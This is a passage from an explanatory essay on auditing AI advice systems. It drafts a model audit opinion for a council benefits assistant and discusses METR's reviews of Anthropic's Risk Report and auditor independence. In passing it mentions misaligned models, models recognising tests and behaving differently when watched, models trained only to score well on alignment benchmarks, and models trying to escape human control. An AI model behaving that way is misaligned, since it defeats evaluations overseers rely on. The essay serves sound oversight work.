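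If at most 1% of answers are wrong for the question as typed, but 5% of users leave out a fact that would change the advice, up to 6% of users could get seriously wrong advice. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues suggests this gap can be much larger. The auditor could measure it by interviewing 200 consenting users about their full circumstances and comparing the right advice with what the assistant told them.

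An argument that depends on several uncertain steps is less likely to hold than any one of them. If the steps are independent, and steps 1, 2 and 4 each have a 95% chance of holding while step 3 has a 70% chance, the whole argument has a 60% chance (0.95³ × 0.70). Raising step 3 to 90% would bring the total to 77%, while raising one of the others to 99% would bring it only to 63%. The auditor's next week is therefore better spent on interviews than on marking more answers.

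Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a much larger argument of this type. It uses eight numbered claims to assess the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not detected. Four sub-claims support it, each stating only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

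The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent, but less so if one fault could affect several of them. One possible fault of this kind, which the report lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### How reviewers qualify their agreement

Financial auditors have standard opinions for different degrees of doubt, which translate fairly easily to advice:

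| Opinion | Financial accounts | Advice system |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The accounts are right in all important respects | The evidence supports the stated error rate |
| Qualified | They are right except for a particular matter, or the auditor could not check that matter | The evidence supports the rate except for one topic |
| Adverse | They are seriously wrong throughout | The true rate is well above the stated one |
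| Disclaimer | The auditor has too little evidence to judge | The deployer kept no usable logs |

AI evaluators have no equivalent standard, but some of METR's reviews resemble qualified opinions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

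METR disclosed that it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described its review as "relatively lightweight". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The veto is still a weakness, because the public sees only the reviews that a company allows.

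A financial auditor who thought the accounts were probably right but the records inadequate could not give an unmodified opinion. METR reports separately what its reviewers believe and how well the company's evidence supports that belief. METR (2026) had done the same in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim about the risk of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Its own tests of the model helped persuade it. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no".

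In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the conclusion depends on evidence they can't check.

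### Model wording for an advice system

In an opinion, auditors should claim only what they measured. Bakshi and colleagues, for example, state that they measured changes in financial advice, not harm to clients.

The opinion should also give a rate, since a system whose answers vary by chance cannot simply pass or fail. For the benefits assistant, it might read:

> *Qualified opinion on the benefits assistant, 15 October 2026.* The auditor tested version 3.2 of the assistant in September 2026, with the model, settings, instructions and guidance documents listed in the appendix. It drew 630 questions at random from the 41,000 that people typed into the council's website in English between 1 June and 31 August 2026, and sent each once, as a single message, from an ordinary user account. Benefits specialists failed an answer if someone who acted on it could lose a benefit or receive an overpayment.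 Two answers failed. The specialists also found 90 of 100 errors that the auditor had planted. Allowing for errors they missed, the auditor is 95% confident that the failure rate for questions like these is below about 1.1%, which would be about 450 of the 41,000 answers. This opinion excludes questions about repaying an overpayment because the sample contained only 32. None of those failed, but their failure rate could be as high as 9%. The auditor did not examine the model's training or internal calculations, because the developer did not give access. It also did not examine longer conversations, other languages, attempts to manipulate the assistant, whether people described their circumstances fully, or what they did after reading the advice. This opinion expires on 31 March 2027. It becomes void earlier if anyone changes the model, settings or instructions, or if topics absent from the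 sample make up more than 2% of questions in any month. If a benefit rule or guidance document changes, it becomes void for the questions affected. The council paid a fee agreed in advance and could point out factual errors, but could not veto or edit this opinion.

The expiry date falls just before April, when UK benefit rates usually change. The other conditions follow a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should list their assumptions and lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. The council could use software to compare the running system with the appendix every day and to take the opinion off its website if they differ.

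Brundage and colleagues also suggest publishing a summary or redacted version of the report and giving the full version to the organisation's board and, in some cases, its regulator. The council's full report could include the failed conversations, which may contain details of people's health or debts.

### Who pays, and who is qualified

If the council chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose next year's contract if its opinion is harsh. Mökander and colleagues note that private auditors have an incentive to innovate but depend on good relations with the companies they audit, which increases the risk of collusion. They list as alternatives a government agency, an industry body funded by its members, a non-profit funded by grants and donations, and an international organisation funded by governments.

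Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. For advice systems, a regulator could appoint the auditors and pay them from a levy on every deployer.

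Social ties, as well as money, can threaten an auditor's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors with comparable ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

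METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The concern about authority remains, because a company that can end an evaluator's access can do so when the findings become inconvenient. A law or contract guaranteeing access for a fixed term would reduce this problem.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. An audit of the benefits assistant needs someone who knows benefit law, someone who can design the sample and someone who understands how language models fail. Mökander and colleagues doubt that one organisation will have all the skills for their three layers, and suggest using different auditors for each.

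Councils that use the same assistant could share one model audit and much of the marking, and pay separately only for checks on their own staff and complaints. If 300 councils each wanted 630 answers marked at five minutes each, the marking would take 15,750 hours. That is nearly a year of full-time work for ten specialists who could otherwise be advising claimants.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one for auditors of US public companies, which could withdraw accreditation for poor work. Some of the paper's contributors belong to organisations that already evaluate AI systems, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows. The case for oversight holds regardless of their motives, because a shortage of auditors makes it easier for unqualified firms to sell audits.

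### Does an audit give false comfort?

An audit could make people trust a system more than the evidence justifies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and training may have taught models only to do well on alignment benchmarks.

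Her argument is about loss of control, which is much harder to test than benefits advice. Specialists can look up and agree on the answers to most benefits questions. Her objection still applies to the parts of an audit that have no established method, such as judging whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test.

If auditors refused to audit, people would still take false comfort from the deployer's own figures. The comptroller's auditors found the error in New York City's accuracy figures. A narrow opinion also gives people reasons for caution. Readers of the draft above, for example, would learn that the auditor did not vouch for advice about repaying an overpayment.

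Few claimants will read the audit opinion. If the council puts an "independently audited" badge beside the chat window, many will assume the audit covered their question. The council could omit the badge and have the assistant send overpayment questions to an adviser, which would protect people whether or not they had read the opinion.
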